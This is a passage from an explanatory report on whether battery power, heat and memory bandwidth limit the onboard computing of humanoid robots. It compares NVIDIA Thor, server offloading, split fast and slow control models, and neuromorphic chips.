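|---|---|---|---|
| 40 W | 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 234 W | 4 hours 9 minutes |
| 130 W | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 324 W | 3 hours |
| 1 kW | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.2 kW | 49 minutes |
| 10 kW | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10.2 kW | 6 minutes |
| 100 kW | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100.2 kW | 35 seconds |

The last row is only arithmetic, since an ordinary battery of this size couldn't deliver 100 kilowatts.

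Running the 1-kilowatt computer for three hours would need a battery of about 3.6 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for a complete battery pack, the battery would weigh 18 kilograms instead of 5. The extra 13 kilograms would add almost a fifth to the robot's weight, so the motors would need more power than their share of the 194 watts.

A runtime of three hours on one charge is typical for a humanoid. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) cites an estimate by the battery maker LG Energy Solution that most run for two to four hours. An industrial shift lasts eight to twelve hours. To work for eight hours on one charge, the reference humanoid would have to limit its total power use to an average of 122 watts, which is less than Thor alone can draw.

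A robot's power draw also surges briefly above the average when it walks, balances or lifts, because many motors are loaded at once. The battery has to hold its voltage through each surge or the robot's controller may cut out, so designers can't choose battery cells only for how much energy they store. According to *ToddlerBot* (2025), which describes a small open-source humanoid, the bench power supplies for full-scale humanoids often exceed 2 kilowatts.

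### Motors and computers

Motors usually use the most energy in a robot and computing comes second, according to *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024. The proportions vary a lot. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) compares two machines:

- A four-legged Unitree GO1 drew 298 watts, of which its cameras, laser scanner and processor took 76 watts, or 26 percent.
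- A small wheeled robot drew 29 watts, of which the same kinds of parts took 12 watts, or 42 percent.

The wheeled robot used far less power for computing, but computing made up a larger share of its total because moving took so little power. Computing can also be the largest use of power on a legged robot. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the computing platform took more than half the power of a different four-legged robot.

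Robots also use a lot of power while staying in place. A legged robot in *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) drew 175 watts on standby, and walking added about 403 watts. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model*, Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) measured 135 watts for a Unitree G1 humanoid at rest, including its computers. Moving one arm added at most 27 watts. A standing humanoid generally has to keep its motors working to stay balanced.

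Designers can free some power for computing by changing how a robot moves. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7-kilogram humanoid that can walk or roll on wheels built into its legs. At one metre per second, it drew 173 watts walking and 111 watts rolling. Moving the joints took 94 watts when walking and 32 when rolling, which leaves about 79 watts in both cases for motor losses, electronics and computing. Rolling instead of walking saved 62 watts, almost half of what Thor draws at full power.

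### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Thor produces up to 130 watts of heat in a module measuring 10 by 8.7 centimetres, and a metal plate and a heat pipe carry it away. In tests for *LoopQ* (2026), Thor ran at full power with its fan at maximum, stayed at or below 56 °C and didn't have to slow down. But it was controlling a simulated robot, so it didn't share a closed torso with hot motors and a battery.

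A 1-kilowatt computer would need much more cooling than a 130-watt one. If the air passing through the robot warms by 20 °C, it takes about 5 litres of air a second to remove 130 watts and about 40 to remove a kilowatt. The robot would often give off this heat next to people. Larger fans and heat sinks would take up space in the torso that the battery could use.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, describe an "energy-compute–thermal trilemma", in which a designer can't improve one of the three without making another worse. More computing drains the battery faster and produces more heat, while a larger battery or more cooling adds weight and bulk.

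### A fast chip with slow memory

Thor's advertised peak is 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about twice the common estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. By that measure, a robot can already carry a computer that matches the brain's computing power while using 130 watts.

Thor reaches its peak figure only when many of the numbers in a model are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Without this shortcut, according to NVIDIA, it performs 1,035 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 517 trillion at 8 bits. At 16 bits it performs about 258 trillion, a quarter of the brain estimate.

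Memory cuts the usable speed much further. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, about a seventieth of what a Rubin GPU can read. To write a single reply, the chip rereads a language model's active parameters for every token and performs only two operations with each. At 4 bits, each byte holds two parameters, so Thor performs four operations for every byte it reads:

273 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 4 = 1.1 × 10¹² operations per second

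That is about a thousandth of its 4-bit peak, even without the sparsity shortcut.

The T3000, a smaller version of Thor that NVIDIA plans to sell from early 2027, has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at the same 273 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole memory about 8.5 times a second. A model that filled the memory could therefore generate at most about 8.5 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic was. The version of Thor in the reference humanoid has 128 gigabytes and can read all of it only about twice a second.

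The T3000 has less than half the larger version's peak computing speed and uses about half the power, yet NVIDIA reports similar performance on language and robot models. That makes sense if memory bandwidth limits how fast the models run. A comparison of Thor with its predecessor, Orin, also suggests that bandwidth is the limit. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that Thor has five times Orin's computing power and about 1.3 times its memory bandwidth, but ran the test model only 1.4 times as fast.

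How much this slows a robot depends on how its model produces movements. The test model was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 such models on Thor, one of them in two versions. A single call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds depending on the model, and parameter count explained only 9 percent of the variation.

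The number of steps a model had to perform one after another mattered much more. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its movements as 208 separate tokens. It took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size that plans 16 movements together and refines them over a few steps. Ten of the 19 versions kept up with a simulated robot that needed 20 commands a second.

Better software also cut the time for one model, π0.5, from 318 milliseconds to 44, through compilation, a specialised runtime and 4-bit numbers. After that, memory bandwidth limited the stage that generates movements. This stage performed only 20 to 150 operations for each byte moved to or from memory, and Thor needs about 3,800 to use its 4-bit arithmetic fully. Software still limited the stages that process images and instructions, so slow memory only partly explains why robots get so much less than the advertised speed.

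Running a model faster doesn't necessarily make a robot's battery last longer. In the *LoopQ* tests, storing models at lower precision never reduced the energy that Thor used to complete a set of simulated tasks. That figure included the energy for running the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't need.

### Will power hold back human-level robots?

These limits support an argument that power will hold back human-level robots, even if data centres have plenty of electricity for AGI:

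1. A robot's computing must be on board.
2. The robot can spare at most a few hundred watts for it.
3. Human-level control of a body needs more than that.

Xie and colleagues make part of this case, saying that batteries strictly limit the AI a robot can run on board. They use the point to argue for more efficient chips, not to predict that robots will fall short of people. The case also fails for any robot that can safely do its heavy computing on a server.

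#### Is the budget really a few hundred watts?

Today's humanoids can reasonably spare a few hundred watts for computing, depending on how long they have to run between charges. If the owner accepts 49 minutes per charge, the robot can have the 1-kilowatt computer, but it would use ten batteries in an eight-hour shift instead of three. The electricity would cost about a dollar at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so most of the expense would come from the spare batteries and the time lost changing them.

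The battery also limits average power more tightly than brief peaks. A robot could run a 1-kilowatt computer at full power for one minute in ten, when it had a difficult problem to solve, and leave most of it idle the rest of the time. That would average 100 watts, plus whatever the idle chips drew. The robot would still have to carry the computer and cool it during the busy minute, but its battery would last far longer than 49 minutes.

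Whether a robot can spare a few hundred watts for computing depends on the job. One that must work a full shift without stopping can't spare even the 130 watts for Thor.

#### Does human-level control need more?

No robot yet controls its body as well as a person does across the full range of physical tasks, so nobody can measure how much computing that takes. The brain estimates leave open whether a robot could spare enough power for it. The table gives the power each estimate would require at Thor's efficiency, assuming that Thor reaches its full speed without the sparsity shortcut at 130 watts.

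| Required FLOP/s | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 W | 2.5 W | 1.3 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 500 W | 250 W | 130 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 kW | 25 kW | 13 kW |

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the arithmetic alone would need no more than a few hundred watts if done at 8-bit precision or lower. At the top of his range, it would need far more power than any humanoid robot's battery could supply. These estimates are for the whole brain, and controlling a body may need only part of that computation.

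Memory requirements strengthen the argument. The lowest earlier estimate of the brain's storage, 3 terabytes, would fill the memory of 24 Thors, which together draw up to 3.1 kilowatts. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Thors, drawing up to 100 kilowatts.

But AI systems already do a lot with less memory than that. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. Five Thors could hold it and a long context while drawing up to 650 watts, and at that power the reference humanoid would run for about 69 minutes. Since the model uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, the memory bandwidth of a single Thor would be enough for about 17 tokens a second, if the five could exchange data quickly enough. A language model like this can't control a body, but it could do much of a robot's planning, and it would need only two or three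 times the power budget.

Control is harder than planning in that the robot has to respond to events as they happen. Vishwanathan and colleagues say that a generally useful robot will need a model with 10 to 100 billion parameters that issues at least 10 to 20 commands a second. Their 7-billion-parameter test model took 20 to 30 seconds per step on Orin and Thor, which is 200 to 300 times too slow for 10 commands a second. In their simulations, larger models missed that target even with much faster memory.

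This is the most direct evidence that human-level control needs more computing power than a robot can carry, but it depends on a slow way of producing movements. The test model generates reasoning text before it acts, and it reads its parameters again for every token. When Xu and colleagues ran a newer reasoning model from the same family on Thor, a call took at most 6.3 seconds.

A model can instead produce many movements each time the computer reads its parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which Thor can read in 0.18 seconds. If each reading produces 50 movements, as a call to π0.5 does, the robot has enough commands for 2.5 seconds at 20 a second. It could look at the scene again and change its plan about every fifth of a second, which is close to the time a person needs to react to something they see. This is a best case, because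 it leaves out the small extra network that refines the movements, and current software processes images and instructions several times more slowly than the hardware allows.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that when a robot plans many movements at once, the further ahead it commits itself, the less promptly it can react. Some designs deal with this by using a small model to control the movements many times a second and a large one to update the plan less often. The large model then doesn't have to meet the 10-to-20-command target, which removes much of the difficulty that Vishwanathan and colleagues found.

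On present evidence, human-level control would far exceed a humanoid's power budget only if it needed computing power near the top of Carlsmith's range or several terabytes of memory. Both are possible. If the requirement is closer to that of today's large AI models, a humanoid could run the system now but would have a shorter running time, and more efficient chips would gradually reduce that loss.

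### Cars and machines with cables

The power argument hardly applies to cars. An electric car uses around 15 kilowatts at a steady speed, so adding a 1-kilowatt computer would shorten its range by about 6 percent. The same computer would cut the reference humanoid's running time by almost three quarters. The car also has far more room for fans and radiators.

Huang (2026), in *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots*, reports that car battery technology would need significant upgrades to power humanoid robots, and that the market for these robots is too small and too varied to spread the cost. The battery also has to fit inside the robot's torso.

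A factory robot arm can draw several kilowatts from the mains, and its computer can sit in a cooled cabinet beside it. A humanoid that works in one place could also use a cable, though it might trip over it. If human-level control turns out to need 10 kilowatts, these plugged-in machines could have it long before mobile robots that run on batteries.

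## Running a robot's mind on board, elsewhere or on other chips

A robot with a good network connection can do some of its computing on a server. It can send camera images to the server and get movement commands back, so its battery only has to power the body, a radio and a small processor. The server can draw kilowatts without shortening the robot's running time, but the commands arrive later than they would from an onboard computer, and the robot depends on the network.

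Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, tested this trade-off by running the same robot software on computers a robot can carry, on nearby servers and in a cloud data centre. They used three machines: Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with an arm; TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled robot without an arm; and a pair of SO-101 arms costing about $300 each. They repeated each task 20 times. The table compares two onboard computers, Thor and a 32-gigabyte version of its predecessor Orin, with an A100 GPU in the cloud.

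| Task | Machine | Orin | Thor | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a roll of tape between two arms and put it in a box within 70 seconds | SO-101 arms | 30% succeed | 80% succeed | 80% succeed |
| Turn a corner and avoid an unexpected obstacle | TurtleBot 4 | 100% succeed | 100% succeed | 100% succeed |
| Check whether the laboratory door is open | Stretch 3 | 511 seconds | 360 seconds | 312 seconds |
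| Build a labelled map from 30 seconds of video | TurtleBot 4 | 4.8 times as long as the A100 | 1.6 times as long | – |
| Plan how to grab a frying pan by predicting video | Recorded video only | Too little memory | 19 seconds per call | 6 seconds per call |

The tape task used π0.5, which plans 50 movements per call. A call took about 60 milliseconds on the A100, 144 on Thor and 440 on Orin. With Orin, the arms ran out of planned movements before the next plan arrived, so they moved in jerks and often missed or dropped the tape. The difference between 16 successes and 6 is unlikely to be chance, even though twenty attempts is a small sample.

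Thor did as well as the A100 at this task, so the result is evidence only against weak onboard computers. Neither chip could handle the frying-pan task, because its model, DreamZero, has to finish each call in under a second, which currently takes a pair of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips. The rest of the software needs about 50 gigabytes of memory in total, which Thor has and this Orin doesn't.

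### What a server saves

Stretch 3 has a 216-watt-hour battery, and its motors and sensors draw 30 watts. If a server does the computing, the robot needs only a 6-watt Raspberry Pi board to send and receive data. Pohland and colleagues found that a large onboard computer drains the battery up to 160 percent faster than this, which implies a total draw of 36 × 2.6 = 94 watts, 64 of them for the computer:

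- computing on a server: 216 watt-hours ÷ 36 watts = 6 hours
- computing on board: 216 watt-hours ÷ 94 watts = 2.3 hours

The server therefore extends the robot's running time by as much as 3.7 hours. A robot whose body uses more power gains proportionally less. The humanoid described earlier, which needs 194 watts for everything except its computer, would run for 4.9 hours instead of 3 if a 6-watt board replaced a Thor running at full power. It would still run for 4.9 hours if the server drew 10 kilowatts. A 10-kilowatt computer on board would empty its battery in six minutes.

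Six watts may be too little for a robot that streams a lot of video. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sending one image over Wi-Fi took hundreds of millijoules. At 0.2 joules per image, sending 30 images a second from each of three cameras would use 18 watts, and Stretch 3 would run for 4 hours instead of 6.

Offloading also moves energy use to the server without necessarily reducing it. Sharing a server among robots helps, because a robot's model sits idle while the robot carries out its plan. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, served up to 64 robots from one machine with four GPUs and met 98 percent of the deadlines. If each GPU drew 700 watts, as an H100 does at full power, the GPUs alone would use about 44 watts per robot. For comparison, they ran Thor at 70 watts.

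### Delay and bandwidth

An arm moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so even a short delay can make it miss. Pohland and colleagues ran the tape task from a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer used as a nearby server. With an ideal connection, the arms succeeded 80 percent of the time. When they added a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way, success fell to 70 percent. Switching to the faster A100 brought it back to 80 percent.

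If these tests also used 20 attempts, the fall from 80 to 70 percent means only two more failures, which could easily be chance. Success at avoiding the hidden obstacle also fell with a similar delay, from 100 to 80 percent, which makes a real effect more likely.

A fast server can save more time than the network adds. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long π0, a 2.7-billion-parameter predecessor of π0.5, takes to turn a camera image into a movement command, with NVIDIA's B100 as the server chip.

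| Where the model runs | Connection | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100, nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100, nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100, in a distant data centre | 4G, then a slow link | 273 ms |

These are best-case figures. On one GPU that Jiang and colleagues checked, good software reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed, and a busy network would add delay. Even so, the onboard computer performs better only when the connection is poor.

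The server's advantage grows with the size of the model. By the same calculation, a B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter model 9.6 times a second, while Thor could run a 17-billion-parameter one only about twice a second. A nearby server with existing hardware can therefore roughly meet the target Vishwanathan and colleagues set for a generally useful robot.

Bandwidth could be a bigger problem for a fleet. In the tape task, three cameras sending lossless video used about 100 megabits a second. Jiang and colleagues assume upload speeds of 2,000 megabits a second for Wi-Fi 7 and 80 for 5G, so Wi-Fi 7 could support about 20 such robots and 5G couldn't support one. Compressing the video to 6.5 to 12 megabits a second worsened the robot's performance, by nearly 20 percent in some tests.

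But a robot may not need to stream all that video. A model like π0 takes three images as input per call, each 224 pixels on a side. Sending them uncompressed twice a second, a typical rate for π0, takes only about 7 megabits a second, and ten calls a second would take 36.

A robot may lose its connection when it leaves the building or enters a lift, so it needs enough computing power on board to stop safely or finish what it was doing.

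### Fast reflexes and slow reasoning

A robot has to react quickly to catch a slipping cup but can take longer to decide which cup to wash. It can therefore use a small onboard model for movements and run a large one less often, either on board or on a server.

Splitting one model between a server and the robot would usually be slower than running the whole model on Thor. If the server runs the large part that interprets the scene and the robot runs the small part that generates movements, the server has to send its intermediate results to the robot. Jiang and colleagues estimate that for π0 this takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G.

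Cao and colleagues avoid the transfer by giving the robot a separate model with only 7.4 million parameters. It looks at the current camera images and the robot's recent movements and predicts the next few movements, while a server running a model about 400 times larger takes over at regular intervals. One prediction on a small Jetson computer took 21 milliseconds and 0.12 joules, compared with 289 milliseconds and 40 joules for a call to the large model on a workstation GPU. (Both energy figures leave out what the hardware uses when idle.)

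On a real SO-101 arm, this arrangement cut calls to the large model by 70 to 72 percent with no measured drop in success rate. The tasks were simple, such as putting a ping-pong ball in a bowl, and the small model had learned each one from about 80 demonstrations. The small model needs little computation to repeat a skill it has learned, but the robot still needs the large model for anything new.

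The large model's plans also go out of date while the robot moves. Many robots start computing the next plan before they finish carrying out the current one, which reduces waiting but bases the new plan on an old view of the scene. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027) measured the effect in 43,200 simulated attempts. With more overlap between planning and moving, robots finished up to 3.9 times as fast, but their success rate fell by up to 56 percentage points. The drop varied a lot between models and was smallest for π0.5.

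Training can largely fix this. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) use a large model to write a compact summary of the scene and task. A smaller model combines the latest summary with live camera images to choose each movement. During training, they paired current images with summaries of earlier moments, so the smaller model learned to work with outdated ones. The table gives its success rate on simulated tasks.

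| How often the large model runs | Trained only on fresh summaries | Trained on old summaries as well |
|---|---|---|
| In step with the smaller model | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| 2.5 times a second | 23.5% | 84.8% |
| Once a second | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| Once every two seconds | 2.0% | 81.8% |

Dey and colleagues conclude that the large model can run a tenth as often as usual with no significant loss. That would cut the energy it uses for computing by up to 90 percent, although a robot running it on board would still need enough memory to hold it.

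The robot also reacts better. In another simulated test, the researchers moved the target object 5 centimetres just before the robot reached it. Their system still succeeded 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for a conventional model of the same type and size. A robot that fails this often is still far from matching human reflexes.

### Matching the chip to the work

The two kinds of work also suit different hardware. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, found that the part of π0 that interprets the scene keeps over 90 percent of a GPU's processing units busy. The part that generates movements uses only 20 to 40 percent, because it spends much of its time waiting for memory. They also compared π0 on five chips:

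| Chip | Price | Time per call | Energy used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop GPU | $3,500 | 102 ms | 2.4 kJ |
| NVIDIA Thor | $3,400 | 246 ms | 1.3 kJ |
| NVIDIA Orin | $1,999 | 921 ms | 1.9 kJ |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | $1,030 | 818 ms | 2.6 kJ |
| Intel Arc B60 | $599 | 307 ms | 6.4 kJ |

The energy figures must cover many calls, since using 1.3 kilojoules in 246 milliseconds would require more than 5 kilowatts. Orin has a lower power limit than Thor but used almost 50% more energy because it took nearly four times as long. The cheapest chip used five times as much energy as Thor. A low power limit or a low price is therefore a poor guide to how long a robot's battery will last.

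Memory access slows movement generation partly because the model refines each plan over several steps and rereads the same parameters at each one. Jung and colleagues suggest keeping those parameters in memory on the processor itself. Brain-inspired chips take this idea much further.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain. They compute only when a signal arrives, so the inactive parts of a network use little energy. They also keep memory beside the processing circuits, which shortens the distance signals travel. Moving signals uses much of the energy in both brains and ordinary chips. Similarly, each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes, so a still scene produces almost no data.

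In-memory chips go further and compute inside the memory. In one common design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and a shared wire adds the currents from many cells. The weights never have to move, but electrical noise limits the precision, and converting between analog and digital signals uses energy. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) list such chips among their hopes for the next five years.

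The largest neuromorphic systems are still much smaller than a human brain. The figures come from Intel, which built Hala Point, and from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), which describes a Zhejiang University machine.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 W |
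| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | about 100 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 W |

Matching the brain's neurons with copies of Hala Point would take about 230 kilowatts, and matching its synapses would take 2 to 20 megawatts. Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times as fast as a human brain, according to All About Industries, so each copy might replace several if it only had to match the brain's speed.

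We can't work out from these figures how much power human-level intelligence needs. Hala Point has roughly as many neurons as an owl's brain, but nobody knows how to connect them to do what an owl's brain does. With random connections, it could use just as much energy and do nothing useful. A designer can also lower the energy per synapse by making each synapse simpler, but a task may then need more of them. Most language models have no spiking neurons, so energy per synapse can't be used to compare them with a neuromorphic chip. A fairer comparison is energy per finished task, provided that both systems do the task equally well.

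### Results on useful tasks

Measured results on small jobs are good. Speck, a chip that combines an event camera with a neuromorphic processor, draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). Even 15 milliwatts is less than one eight-thousandth of Thor's full power, though Speck does far simpler work.

Language models have gained less from neuromorphic chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model designed to avoid multiplying matrices that runs on Loihi 2, the type of chip used in Hala Point. The model generated text almost three times as fast as conventional language models on a small Jetson computer and used about half as much energy per token. Some of that gain may come from the model's design rather than the chip.

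Running the same model took at least 14 times as much energy per token on an H100 as on Loihi 2. But both chips handled one request at a time, which is realistic for a robot but wastes energy in a data centre. Processing many requests together, as described earlier, could close most or all of the gap for a busy H100.

The advantage on ordinary arithmetic is also small. Intel says Hala Point can reach 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, according to Data Center Dynamics. NVIDIA's ratings for a Rubin GPU work out to almost 10 trillion.

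Memory is the main obstacle to running larger models on neuromorphic chips. These chips mostly use SRAM, a fast type of memory that sits on the processor and costs more than 20 times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM. Fellous and colleagues say this still limits the chips to small recognition tasks. DRAM is cheaper but works best when a program reads data in a predictable order, and the spikes that carry signals in these chips arrive unpredictably.

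Hala Point's total memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes a second, about 3,000 times as much per watt as Thor's. But at one byte per synapse, its 1,152 chips hold only 128 gigabytes of weights, the same as the memory of a single Thor. If each parameter needed one synapse, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 would fill eight Hala Points, which would draw about 20 kilowatts. Five Thors could hold the same model and would draw 650 watts.

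A robot's reflexes need much less memory. Each of Hala Point's chips has about 110 million synapses and accounts for a little over 2 watts of the system's power. The 7.4-million-parameter model that Cao and colleagues used for quick movements would take up less than a tenth of one chip, although engineers would have to adapt it to compute with spikes. Fellous and colleagues also recommend using smartphone processors in robots, because competition in the smartphone market has produced the best battery-powered AI processors available.
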